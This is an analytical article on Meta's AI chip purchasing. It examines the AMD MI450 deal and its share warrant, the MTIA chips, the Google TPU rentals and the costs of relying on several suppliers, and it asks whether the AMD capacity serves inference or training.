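| Memory speed (TB per second) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Memory size (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
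| 8-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Power (watts) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

Between the 400 and the 450, Meta doubled memory speed but raised 8-bit arithmetic speed by only 17%, which is a sensible trade for decode. Power also rose by 17%, so if memory speed is the only limit, the 450 produces about 71% more tokens per watt. Meta also gave the 450 special support for 4-bit numbers, which halve the data the chip must read compared with 8-bit numbers.

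Meta said that GPU makers usually design chips for the hardest job, training large generative models, and then sell the same chips for inference, where they are often less cost-effective. This criticism applies to AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's. Meta designed its own MTIA 450 and 500 chips for inference first and treated training as secondary. If Meta holds this view, it presumably expects its own chips to be its cheapest inference hardware in the long run, and AMD's GPUs to supply capacity until MTIA is ready or do work that MTIA can't.

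Meta wrote that the 450's memory would be much faster than that of "existing leading commercial products". Figures from Tom's Hardware support this for Google's Ironwood, which reads 7.37 TB per second, and Amazon's Trainium3, which reads 4.9. But in 2027 the 450 will have to compete with Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI450, neither of which was on sale when Meta made the comparison.

The 450, code-named Arke, has made good progress since. Meta received the first 12 samples from TSMC on 1 September, and they performed within 2% to 3% of its simulations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026). Engineers immediately ran models from Meta and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Twelve chips are enough to find serious design faults but too few to show much about how reliably a data center full of them would work. Yee Jiun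 Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, said that several months of debugging and tuning remained, according to *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* (杨).

Song also said that Meta's chips ran AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping. Meta had committed to deploy more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months, about as much as its firm order with AMD. A gigawatt would power about 700,000 Arke chips, which draw 1,400 watts each, if none of it went to CPUs, networking or cooling.

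Meta had also planned to start producing a chip called Iris in September, according to the memo that The News International described. Iris is probably the MTIA 400, because Meta was already using the 300 and has given the 450 and 500 other code names.

*MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes Meta's first training chip, the 300, as optimized for ranking and recommendation models. Meta has had difficulty building a chip to train large generative models, according to *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips* (2026). It had planned one called Olympus, for both training and inference, to arrive in 2028 or 2029. Song said in September that Meta had cancelled it, partly because of cost. He said it would be completely unacceptable to a company building several gigawatts if a chip for both jobs cost about 30% more.

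The reasoning is sound if Meta can keep its inference chips busy. A chip that costs 30% more is worth buying only if its flexibility lets Meta use it for at least 30% more hours, for example by training models on it at night while few people are using Meta's assistants. But when Meta gave up Olympus, it accepted that for years it would rely on other companies' chips to train its largest models. MTIA may eventually reduce what Meta spends on GPUs for inference, but it does not give Meta an alternative to Nvidia for large-scale training, which AMD and Google could provide.

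Meta has also dropped at least one possible chip partner. Korean media reported in June that Samsung had stopped work on a custom chip for Meta at Meta's request (Farooqui, 2026, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*). The reason is not known.

### Broadcom, Google and Amazon

In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership on MTIA, with an initial commitment of more than one gigawatt. The gigawatt Song mentioned in September is probably largely the same one, so adding the two would overstate Meta's plans. Broadcom also helps Google build its chips, so Meta's own chips and the ones it rents from Google, both alternatives to Nvidia's, share a designer and a manufacturer.

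Google originally built its chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for its own AI services. On 26 February, two days after the AMD deal, The Information reported that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs through Google Cloud for several years at a cost of billions of dollars. Meta and Google declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Meta was also discussing buying TPUs for its own data centers, possibly from 2027.

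The rental was for both training and running Meta's next large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google TPUs for AI training* (Gülen, 2026) noted that most of Nvidia's rivals win inference work rather than training. The rental is the best evidence that Meta wanted alternatives to Nvidia for training too, and it counts against the idea that Meta assigns each supplier a single kind of work.

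Google had its own reasons to offer Meta good terms. Google Cloud executives wanted TPU sales to reach up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which was then about $200 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. Meta is one of the few customers large enough to help much toward a goal of up to $20 billion a year.

By October Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In early December it was close to two more agreements. One was for a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other was for computing capacity from Google Cloud. Each could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but the terms were not final, according to Faisal's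 *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (2026). The lease would take about three-quarters of the capacity that Crux hopes to rent out in 2027.

If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, Meta would pay Crux more than $53 billion per gigawatt over five years. The AMD order works out at about $10 billion per gigawatt using Reuters' total of up to $60 billion, or $17 billion using the larger total that Chapman reported. The comparison is rough because the lease presumably includes the building, its operation and borrowing costs, which Meta doesn't buy from AMD. Still, a company that mainly wanted to pay less for chips would not obviously choose such a lease. It makes more sense for a company that needs more capacity soon and can't build enough of its own in time.

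In April Meta also agreed to rent hundreds of thousands of Amazon's Graviton CPUs for several years, in a deal worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026). Together with AMD's EPYC and Nvidia's Grace and Vera, this gives Meta three outside sources of server CPUs. Using several suppliers is easier for CPUs than for GPUs because most server software already runs on more than one kind of CPU.

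### The costs of variety

Software is probably the largest cost. Engineers have to get each model working on each kind of chip, make it run fast, and check that its answers are as good as on the other chips. Answers can differ because chips round numbers differently, especially in the four-bit and eight-bit formats that make inference cheap. If Meta had ten important models and four families of AI chip, and had to adapt each model to each family separately, it would have 40 jobs instead of ten, and each new model would add four more.

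This work can split the effort of engineers who could otherwise improve one system. For example, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, rebuilt it on JAX, Google's AI framework, to support TPUs. They then had to maintain a second version of the code, which diverged from the main one, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

Spare parts are a smaller cost, but easier to calculate. Suppose Meta expects 100 chips to fail before its next delivery of spares. If failures are random and independent, the number will usually be within 20 of that, so Meta should keep about 120 spares. If it divides the same fleet equally among four kinds of chip, it expects 25 failures of each and needs about 35 spares of each, or 140 in all. The safety margin doubles from 20 to 40 because a spare AMD chip can't replace a broken Nvidia one.

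Meta needs more spare computing capacity for the same reason. If demand for one product suddenly rises, the chips that run it may fill up while others sit idle, unless the product also runs well on the others. Meta has considered selling its surplus computing power to other companies, which would recover some of the cost. The plan made investors worry that Meta had bought too much, according to 财联社. Zuckerberg denied having a surplus and said demand was so strong that renting out capacity was more profitable. But outside customers would probably find Nvidia's chips easiest to use, because most AI software supports them best, so Meta may be left with the hardware that is hardest to rent out.

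### What common software and open racks can do

Meta can avoid much of the repeated work by using PyTorch, the most widely used software framework for building AI models, which began at Meta. An engineer describes a model once in PyTorch, and a compiler for each chip translates it into instructions for that chip. In the example above, Meta would write ten models and maintain four compilers, which is 14 jobs instead of 40. Meta said it could run the same production models on GPUs and its own MTIA chips without rewriting them.

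Google has adopted the same approach. It built TorchTPU so that customers could move PyTorch programs to its chips "with minimal code changes", according to Google's *TorchTPU*. Engineers from Meta and Google presented it together at a PyTorch conference in 2026. In their slides, *TorchTPU*, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) called mixed fleets "the new standard" and the ability to move software between chips "an operational necessity". Meta's use of TPUs in production relies on a version of SGLang built this way. In a post by LMSYS (2026), Bill Jia, a Google vice president, said that the company's work on SGLang was removing the "migration tax" on developers. Google sells the chips that developers would migrate to, so its claim that moving takes little work deserves some caution.

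Common software helps less with kernels, the small programs for heavily used operations such as matrix multiplication. A kernel's speed depends on how it moves data through a particular chip. Triton, a language for writing kernels, lets engineers reuse some kernel code, but they often have to retune it for each chip. For MTIA, Meta wrote its own compilers, communication software and debugging tools. It also replaced important operations in vLLM, another common program for running language models, with MTIA versions. According to SemiAnalysis, TPU kernels remain specific to TPUs even with TorchTPU. PyTorch therefore helps much more with getting a model to run on a new chip than with making it run as fast as the chip allows. With gigawatts of equipment, a 10% loss of speed would waste as much power as a large data center uses.

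Meta has begun to use AI agents to write kernels. If the agents become good at it, supporting several chips should cost much less, and having several suppliers would be more attractive to Meta than it was in February.

Shared hardware designs bring a similar partial benefit. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use the same chassis, racks and networking, so Meta can install a new generation where it had planned to put an older one. Both MTIA and Helios follow standards from the Open Compute Project, which make it easier for one data center to house either. But Meta can't combine AMD and MTIA chips into one system in the same rack, because each company connects the 72 chips in its rack in its own way. Meta would have to replace the whole rack to change supplier.

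Software support may help explain why Meta gave AMD such a large order. When a new open model comes out, the vLLM and SGLang projects focus on getting it to run on Nvidia's chips immediately, and their support for AMD is "passable", according to SemiAnalysis. In September 2026 they did not yet offer the same launch-day support for TPUs, so AMD was behind Nvidia but probably the easiest of the large alternatives to adopt. This matters less to Meta than to most buyers, because Meta trains its own models and employs engineers to tune them. It would matter more if Meta wanted to rent out its AMD capacity to companies that run open models.

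## The view that AMD paid for the order with its shares

Sceptics of the deal point to the warrant that gave Meta the right to buy almost 10% of AMD for next to nothing. Acton (2026) called this a "shares-for-chips arrangement" in *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*. On this view, AMD's GPUs only had to be cheaper than the alternatives once Meta subtracted the value of the shares. They did not have to be better than Nvidia's at inference, and Meta did not have to want a second supplier very badly.

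This view would explain the jump in scale better than the other two, because the warrant vests in full only if Meta buys six gigawatts of chips.

### How the warrant works

AMD summarized the terms in its filing of 24 February. To get all 160 million shares, Meta has to complete four steps:

1. Meta buys the GPUs. A first batch of shares, or tranche, vests (becomes Meta's to claim) when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt. More tranches vest as Meta's purchases grow, and full vesting requires all six gigawatts.
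2. AMD's share price reaches a set level for each tranche. The levels rise to $600 for the last one, about three times the price when the companies signed.
3. Meta fulfills "certain other technical and commercial conditions".
4. Meta pays one cent per share, by 23 February 2031. The full 160 million would cost it $1.6 million, or it could pay by giving up a few thousand of the shares.

AMD did not give the size of each tranche in this summary, and it kept the technical and commercial conditions confidential. ABI Research, a technology research firm, expects the conditions to cover delivery schedules, system integration, regulatory approvals and, most importantly, how well software performs on ROCm. If so, AMD is paying Meta partly for help with software performance, which is AMD's weakest point.

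Shipments began only in the second half of 2026, so the deadline gives Meta about four and a half years to buy all six gigawatts. If Meta slows down, it may lose the later tranches of shares.

Meta can sell the shares, within some limits, and AMD agreed to register them for public sale if Meta demands it. The warrant therefore works much like a rebate, except that its value depends on AMD's share price.

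### What the rebate is worth

The table compares the value of all 160 million shares with what Meta pays for the hardware. AMD has spoken only of "double-digit billions" per gigawatt, so $20 billion is a reasonable assumption. The last column uses the $10 billion implied by Reuters' lower total.

| AMD share price | Value of all the shares | Value per gigawatt | Share of a $20 billion price | Share of a $10 billion price |
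|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (about the price at signing) | $32 billion | $5.3 billion | 27% | 53% |
| $454 (late November 2026) | $72.6 billion | $12.1 billion | 61% | 121% |
| $600 (the last price level) | $96 billion | $16 billion | 80% | 160% |

If the lower price per gigawatt is right, the shares Meta stands to receive are already worth more than it would pay for the GPUs. That is one reason to doubt the lower price, though AMD could not have known in February how far its shares would rise.

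The $200 row overstates what AMD gave away at signing. If the share price had stayed at $200, Meta would never have received the tranches that required a higher price. A $200 share also can't have much more than a one-in-three chance of reaching $600, or investors would already pay more for it. If investors put the chance at one in six, each share in the last tranche was worth about $100 to Meta, and less once the estimate allows for the chance that Meta might stop short of six gigawatts.

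A rebate of this size could make up for a somewhat weaker chip, but not a bad one. Suppose AMD and Nvidia both charge $20 billion per gigawatt, and the building and its electricity cost another $15 billion. With a $5.3 billion rebate, Meta pays $29.7 billion for a working gigawatt of AMD hardware, compared with $35 billion for Nvidia's. AMD's hardware is the better buy if it does at least 85% as much work as Nvidia's. With a $12.1 billion rebate, 65% is enough.

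The warrant therefore gives Meta a stronger reason to buy the remaining five gigawatts now than it gave Meta to sign the deal in February. If the tranches are equal, Meta receives about 27 million shares for each further gigawatt it buys, and the higher AMD's share price, the more Meta would lose by buying that capacity from Nvidia instead.

### Paying in shares and paying in cash

AMD's quarterly report to the securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 1.63 billion shares at the end of April. Issuing 160 million more to Meta would give it about 9% of the company and dilute the other shareholders, reducing each one's portion accordingly. Press reports give 10% because they compare the new shares with the existing ones only.

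At $600 a share, giving Meta $96 billion of stock costs the other shareholders as much as giving it $96 billion in cash would. But they bear that cost only if their own shares have risen greatly in value, from $326 billion at $200 a share to $978 billion at $600. Without the new shares, a company of the same total value would be worth about $659 a share, so the other shareholders give up about $59 of a $459 gain on each share.

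AMD could not give a cash discount of the same size. Taking $96 billion off $120 billion of sales would leave $24 billion, but the hardware would cost $54 billion to make at a gross margin of 55%, roughly what AMD expects for the company as a whole. AMD would also lose the money during the years when it most needs cash to buy parts. By autumn 2026 it was holding $11.5 billion of inventory, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report on AMD's third-quarter earnings call.

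One weakness of the arrangement for AMD's shareholders is that the share price can rise for reasons that have little to do with Meta. AMD's shares roughly tripled within eight months of the deal, though Meta had received only its first racks by then. The deal probably helped, but so did sharply rising demand for server CPUs and orders from other AI companies. At November's share price, the warrant would cost shareholders more than twice as much as a fixed discount of $5.3 billion per gigawatt would have.

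### The share price and the vesting so far

AMD's shares have already traded above $600, which put the company's market value above $1 trillion, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. The shares then fell, closing at $504.80 on 30 October and $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). On 24 November, Scott's *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (2026) valued Meta's potential holding at about $72.6 billion, which implies a price of about $454 a share.

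A share price above $600 does not by itself give Meta any shares, because Meta must also make the purchases. AMD's February summary did not explain how long the price must stay above each level. AMD reported that none of the warrant had vested by 28 March, and the first tranche has almost certainly not vested since. Meta was still testing its first Helios systems in late October and planned a broader deployment "in the near future", according to Dina. AMD expected about $17 billion of fourth-quarter revenue from all its products and customers, less than the assumed price of Meta's first gigawatt alone.

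The warrant has nevertheless begun to affect AMD's accounts. In November AMD recorded a charge of $1,097 million for the warrants it had given Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) attributes the charge to the start of deliveries under the two agreements. No cash left the company. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) puts the charge at 66 cents per share. AMD excludes it from non-GAAP earnings, its preferred measure of profit, which came to $2.09 per share that quarter. The charge was equal to almost a third of those earnings, but to less than 1% of the $145 billion that the two warrants would be worth in full at November's share price.

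### The questions on AMD's call

Two analysts put the sceptics' case to Lisa Su on the morning of the announcement. One of them, Vivek Arya of Bank of America, estimated that AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock and would earn $30 billion to $35 billion of net income in return, which he called "an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity "if the product is so good", and whether every MI450 customer would now demand the same.

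Su replied that the deal was "very accretive" to AMD's earnings, meaning it would raise earnings per share even after the dilution. She said the warrant gave both companies an incentive to make the deployment succeed. AMD would gain scale and more mature software, which would help it sell to others, and Meta would share in the benefit. She did not expect every customer to get such terms, because few were as large as Meta.

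Her claim about earnings is compatible with Arya's arithmetic. The new shares increase the total by about 10%, so the deal is accretive in any year when it raises AMD's profit by more than that. Arya's figures imply that it adds $6 billion to $7 billion a year over five years, and AMD earned $1.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the deal should pass that test easily. But this is a weak test for a five-year contract, because the new shares will remain after Meta stops buying and the profit from its order ends.

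Investors sided with Su. AMD's shares had closed at $196.60 the day before and rose more than 9% to $214.89 before the market opened, according to Fintool, a financial information service. Fintool put the increase in AMD's market value that day at $31 billion. If the deal had been an even swap, the price should hardly have moved. Investors presumably saw value beyond the contract, since an order from Meta signals to other buyers that AMD's systems are good enough.

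Some worried about what AMD was getting for its equity. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary published by Briefing.com, said the key question was whether Meta had made firm "take-or-pay" commitments, under which a buyer must pay even for goods it does not take. AMD's shareholders have some protection even without a firm order beyond the first gigawatt, because the later tranches vest only if Meta makes the purchases.

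None of this settles why Meta signed. Su explained why the warrant was good for AMD but did not directly answer Arya's other question, which was why AMD needed it. Timothy Arcuri of UBS pressed the point, saying the terms sounded identical to those AMD had given OpenAI, including the share-price levels, and asking, "would Meta have done this without this deal?"

Su denied that AMD had set out to repeat the OpenAI arrangement. She said AMD and the MI450 "would have done well" without the agreement, but that the company wanted something "transformational", and she cited the deal's scale of six gigawatts over five years. Her answer comes close to conceding part of Arcuri's point. Meta would probably have kept buying AMD's GPUs, but AMD wanted a much bigger commitment and offered equity as part of the deal.

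Another of Su's answers supports Arcuri's case. An analyst asked whether AMD's long-term profit target, published in November 2025, already included the Meta deal. Su said it did not, because the deal was then "still very, very much in the works". AMD had announced the OpenAI warrant on 6 October, so Meta was still negotiating after the terms of that warrant became public, and it would have been odd for so large a customer to accept less. Harsh Kumar of Piper Sandler asked whether AMD had competed against other suppliers for the order or Meta had approached AMD with the idea of a custom chip. Su described a collaboration and did not say whether there were rival bids.

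### What AMD gave OpenAI and Anthropic

The Meta agreement looks much like AMD's earlier deal with OpenAI. AMD (2025) announced a deal for six gigawatts over several generations of GPU, with the first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026. OpenAI received a warrant for 160 million shares, with the same kinds of conditions and the same exercise price of one cent. Unlike Meta's warrant, OpenAI's also has a test of how AMD's stock performs, and it expires about four months earlier, in October 2030. If both companies claimed all their shares, they would together own about a sixth of AMD.

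The same terms could serve different purposes for OpenAI and Meta, though. OpenAI was losing money and needed help to pay for its hardware. It could hope to sell AMD shares, or borrow against them, as it bought more chips. Meta could pay in cash from its very profitable advertising business, so for Meta the warrant was closer to a price cut.

In July 2026 AMD made a different kind of agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would deploy up to two gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs, according to *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts* (Constantin, 2026).

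| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Capacity | 6 gigawatts | Up to 6 gigawatts | Up to 2 gigawatts |
| First gigawatt starts | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| What AMD offers besides chips | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | An investment of up to $5 billion |
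| What AMD gets for it besides sales | Joint work on hardware and software | Joint work on hardware and software | A stake in Anthropic, and Claude's help in developing ROCm |

AMD's terms improved between February and July. Its investment in Anthropic comes to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, less than half of what Meta's warrant was worth per gigawatt at $200 a share. AMD also gets a stake in Anthropic for its $5 billion. If the stake keeps its value, AMD loses only the chance to use that money elsewhere, but it will never get back the shares it issues to Meta.

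Since then, AMD has had less need to offer shares to win orders. In November, its management said that demand exceeded supply and that revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027, 东方财富网 reported. By then, companies including Microsoft and Oracle had Helios racks running, but AMD's charge that month covered warrants only for OpenAI and Meta. Su's prediction that most customers would not get such terms has held up so far.

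However, a chip company may give money to a customer even when its products are strong. Nvidia invests in its customers, and it can sell all the chips it can make. A supplier may do this to secure demand several years ahead or to have a say in what the customer builds. The one-cent warrants are stronger evidence of weakness, because AMD gets no asset in exchange for them. AMD offered them before Helios had shipped and before anyone had run the MI450 in a large data center. It seems to have done so to persuade two very large buyers to go first, and it would probably not have to make such an offer again for the same product.

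### The charge of circular finance

Critics of the AI boom call some of its deals circular. In the simplest case, a chip company invests $5 billion in a customer, which spends the money on that company's chips. The chip company reports $5 billion of sales, but it has paid for them with its own cash and holds shares in the customer instead. If the customer fails, the chip company loses both its investment and its future orders.

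ABI Research responded to this criticism shortly after the Meta deal, pointing out that Nvidia had taken stakes in its customers, whereas Meta could gain a stake in AMD. Meta pays for the chips with its own money, not with cash from AMD. ABI thought the warrants shifted power toward Meta and OpenAI and would give them more influence over AMD's future products. It still saw the deals as a significant sign of confidence in AMD's systems.

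ABI is right about the direction of the payments, but Meta's orders and AMD's share price can reinforce each other. When Meta orders more, AMD's share price tends to rise, which makes the shares that Meta receives for ordering worth more. A fall in the share price would weaken Meta's reason to keep buying when AMD most needed the orders. If AMD's shares fell back to $200, the rebate would shrink to $5.3 billion per gigawatt at most, and Meta could not receive the tranches tied to price levels that AMD had not yet reached.

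AMD also supports some of its customers in a more traditional way, by guaranteeing their data center rent, and this fits the critics' description better than Meta's warrant does. At the end of March, according to AMD, it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of rent for business partners, on leases of up to 15 years. AMD typically has to pay if a partner defaults. It does not name the partners, but Meta would hardly need such help.

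The distinction that ABI drew became less clear in October 2026, when Nvidia bought $3 billion of Meta shares and AMD bought $1 billion. Meta was selling the stock to pay for its AI spending, which includes chips from both companies, so some of their money will presumably come back to them as revenue.

The amounts are too small to explain Meta's purchases. AMD's $1 billion is about 5% of the assumed price of one gigawatt, and AMD gets Meta shares in return. Meta also did not depend on the money. It had launched a $35 billion share sale that week, part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion, and investors asked for about five times as much common stock as it was offering, according to Dina. The larger pledge came from Nvidia, which had given Meta no warrant in February. If AMD had hoped its equity would set it apart as Meta's partner, it now shared that position with its main rival.

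## Whether the AMD capacity is really for inference

Zuckerberg's phrase "efficient inference compute" doesn't specify how much inference Meta will run on its new AMD GPUs. Meta might use them for inference first, or for inference most of the time. It might even be unable to train models on them, for technical or contractual reasons. Zuckerberg's sentence supports at most the first two possibilities. The Decoder's *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta* went a little further and reported that both companies had highlighted inference, as opposed to training, as a key use, though AMD did so only by quoting Zuckerberg.

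Using the AMD GPUs mostly for inference would not make Meta's order unusual. AMD estimates that inference will take about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026). If Meta picked AMD for inference, the share of inference on its AMD GPUs should be higher than that, or at least higher than on its Nvidia GPUs.

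### From serving Llama to training ranking models

Meta started using AMD's MI300X for inference in 2024, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD. In October of that year, Su told investors that Meta was serving all live traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest language model, from MI300X GPUs. Meta had trained the same model on more than 16,000 Nvidia GPUs.

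Memory is a likely reason. At two bytes per weight, the model's 405 billion weights take up 810 GB. A server with eight MI300X GPUs has 1,536 GB of memory, enough to hold them all. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the GPUs Meta trained the model on, has only 640 GB.

Meta also wrote its own software for passing data between MI300X GPUs while they run a language model. The software cut the wait between tokens by about 10%, according to a summary by enggist. Companies rarely do such work for hardware they use only a little.

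By October 2026 Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs. Zhang and colleagues cite that number as evidence that the industry has used AMD's GPUs mainly for inference. The number fits the "hundreds of megawatts" that Su gave in February, since each GPU draws up to 1,000 watts. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the GPUs run chatbots and how many rank posts and advertisements.

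The next generation, the MI350X, was the first AMD GPU that Meta used for training at production scale, and tens of thousands of them now train its recommendation models. If Meta had 300,000 AMD GPUs and used 50,000 of them for this, training would take a sixth of the total. Even if "tens of thousands" meant nearly 100,000 and "hundreds of thousands" meant only 200,000, the share would be about half. So inference has probably been the main use of AMD's GPUs at Meta so far, but Meta can clearly train on them too.

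Zhang and colleagues explain why training took longer. Thousands of GPUs have to stay synchronized and constantly exchange results, which strains the network. Training also needs additional kernels to compute how each parameter should change. Engineers can tune inference by hand for each finished model, but researchers run far more training experiments than they turn into products, so training software has to be fast without hand-tuning.

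The paper compares the MI350X with Nvidia's B200, a GPU of the same generation, as Meta runs them in its own data centers.

| | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size (GB) | 288 | 180 |
| Memory speed (TB per second) | Up to 8 | Up to 8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Link to other GPUs in the server (GB per second, each way) | 538 | 900 |
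| Power limit at Meta (watts) | 1,000 | 750 |

Across a representative set of Meta's recommendation models, the MI350X trained at 101% of the B200's speed. That speed depended on engineers' changes, which made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port of the Nvidia programs. The engineers wrote a tool called Origami that picks a kernel for each matrix multiplication in microseconds, with 93% accuracy compared with exhaustive testing. They also used AI agents to rewrite kernels, making those kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Meta and AMD contributed the improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, so other AMD customers can use them.

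The result is less favorable to AMD per watt. If both GPUs draw as much power as Meta allows, the MI350X does about three-quarters as much training per watt as the B200. Meta holds the B200 below its usual 1,000 watts so that air can cool it, and it would presumably be faster at full power. AMD employees also helped write the paper. But Meta's use of tens of thousands of GPUs for this work is better evidence than the benchmark, because Meta had no need to do that to please a supplier.

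The engineers got much of the gain from the MI350X's larger memory. They processed more examples at once and stored intermediate results that a GPU with less memory would have recomputed. Together with changes in how they divided the models among GPUs, this sped up training by 20%. They used the rest of the memory for larger models and longer user histories, which made predictions slightly more accurate. Large memory is the main technical reason to think AMD's GPUs suit inference, but Meta has found it useful for training too.

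The evidence on training language models is thinner. Zhang and colleagues report successful work on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs but give no speeds. Meta used about eight times as many GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test described on the PyTorch blog, AMD and Meta's PyTorch team trained two large open models on AMD's MI325X. DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, trained about 7.7 times as fast on 1,024 GPUs as on 128, out of a possible eight. The test shows that AMD's GPUs can train such models efficiently at moderate scale, but not that Meta trains its own leading models on them.

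### What the custom GPU is for

Almost none of this history concerns the hardware Meta ordered in February. The first gigawatt will use the custom MI450, which Su described in terms of Meta's "highest volume workloads", without limiting it to inference. She said on the same call that the companies had looked for ways to enhance the standard MI450 "to broaden our workload adoption", which suggests that Meta wanted to move more kinds of work to AMD.

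A July report, *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026), gave the first indication of the chip's memory. It cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the custom GPU would have a third of the standard version's 432 GB, and that AMD had optimized it mainly for recommendation systems. The chip would be much cheaper but less versatile, and Meta would use it only for selected workloads. Neither company announced these details, though the claim is plausible. *AMD targets cloud training and inference* (Peddie, 2026) notes that AMD now offers Helios with a choice of memory, and that the whole MI400 family supports both training and inference.

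If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta did not design the chip mainly for chatbots or agents. In the earlier example of a 50 GB model whose users each need 5 GB of stored context, a GPU with 144 GB has room for 18 users instead of 76. If its memory is just as fast, its total output falls from about 3,530 tokens a second to about 2,570. If AMD saved money by leaving out two-thirds of the memory stacks, memory speed would also fall by two-thirds, and the GPU would produce only about 860 tokens a second. A large enough discount could still make it worth buying, but nobody designing a chip mainly for decode would give it so little memory.

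Ranking is a different kind of inference, closer to prefill than to decode, because a ranking model can process a user's history and score many candidate posts together. It therefore depends more on arithmetic. Meta could also train these models on such a chip, but it would give up the large memory that had just helped it on the MI350X, so the reported design fits running ranking models somewhat better than training them. If Meta does use the chip to run them, Zuckerberg's word "inference" would be accurate, but most readers would have misunderstood it.

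Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, discussed the plans with Su at AMD's event in late July. He said Meta had MI350 GPUs in production on ranking and recommendation and would deploy the MI450 "across the board", according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Such a broad deployment is hard to reconcile with a chip for selected workloads. Perhaps Janardhan was speaking loosely, or meant the whole 6 gigawatts, which cover several generations and could include standard GPUs as well as custom ones.

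In its own account of the conversation, AMD describes the MI300X as the generation on which the companies learned to run AMD's GPUs at very large scale, and writes that the MI350 series "extended the partnership into AI training", including training of the ranking and recommendation models. AMD presents the custom GPU as the next step but doesn't say which workload it is for. It describes the purpose of the joint systems as "large-scale AI training and inference". AMD is unlikely to have presented the partnership as a progression from inference into training if Meta had meant to keep training off the new hardware.

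The same account lists "training, inference, recommendation systems and emerging agentic applications" as separate kinds of work. These overlap under the usual definition of inference, so AMD seems to use the word there mainly for generative models. Zuckerberg may or may not have used it the same way in February, and the difference matters because of the custom chip's reported design.

### AMD's statement of 27 October 2026

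AMD gave its most specific list of workloads when it announced its investment in Meta's shares. Dina reported that, according to AMD, Meta already used Instinct GPUs in production for training and for ranking and recommendation engines. About future use, AMD said only that Meta would deploy a custom Instinct GPU built for Meta's workloads. The list therefore doesn't cover any of the 6 gigawatts, because it describes GPUs Meta already had.

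AMD's press release does not list language-model inference among Meta's current uses, which is surprising because Meta has run Llama on the MI300X. Meta may have moved its newer models to other chips, or AMD may have left the item out, and the omission is weak evidence either way. The list does include some inference, since production ranking is a form of it, but it does not support the idea that Meta's assistants run mainly on AMD's GPUs.

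The support for Muse that AMD described comes from its EPYC server processors, so it is not evidence that AMD's GPUs run the agent's language model.

Zuckerberg came closer to saying that the AMD capacity is for inference when he called AMD "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models". "Running" suggests inference, and "frontier models" suggests Meta's largest language models, but "compute" could mean EPYC CPUs as easily as GPUs.

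AMD also said its Instinct GPUs supported Meta's Muse Spark Open models on the day of their release, according to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026). Anyone with AMD GPUs, including Meta, could then run these models. But chip companies routinely prepare such support for popular open models, and it does not show which hardware Meta uses for its own service.

### Other chips for the same work

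Meta is also buying Nvidia's hardware for inference, as it said a week before the AMD deal. Its inference work could therefore grow without any particular part of it going to AMD's GPUs.

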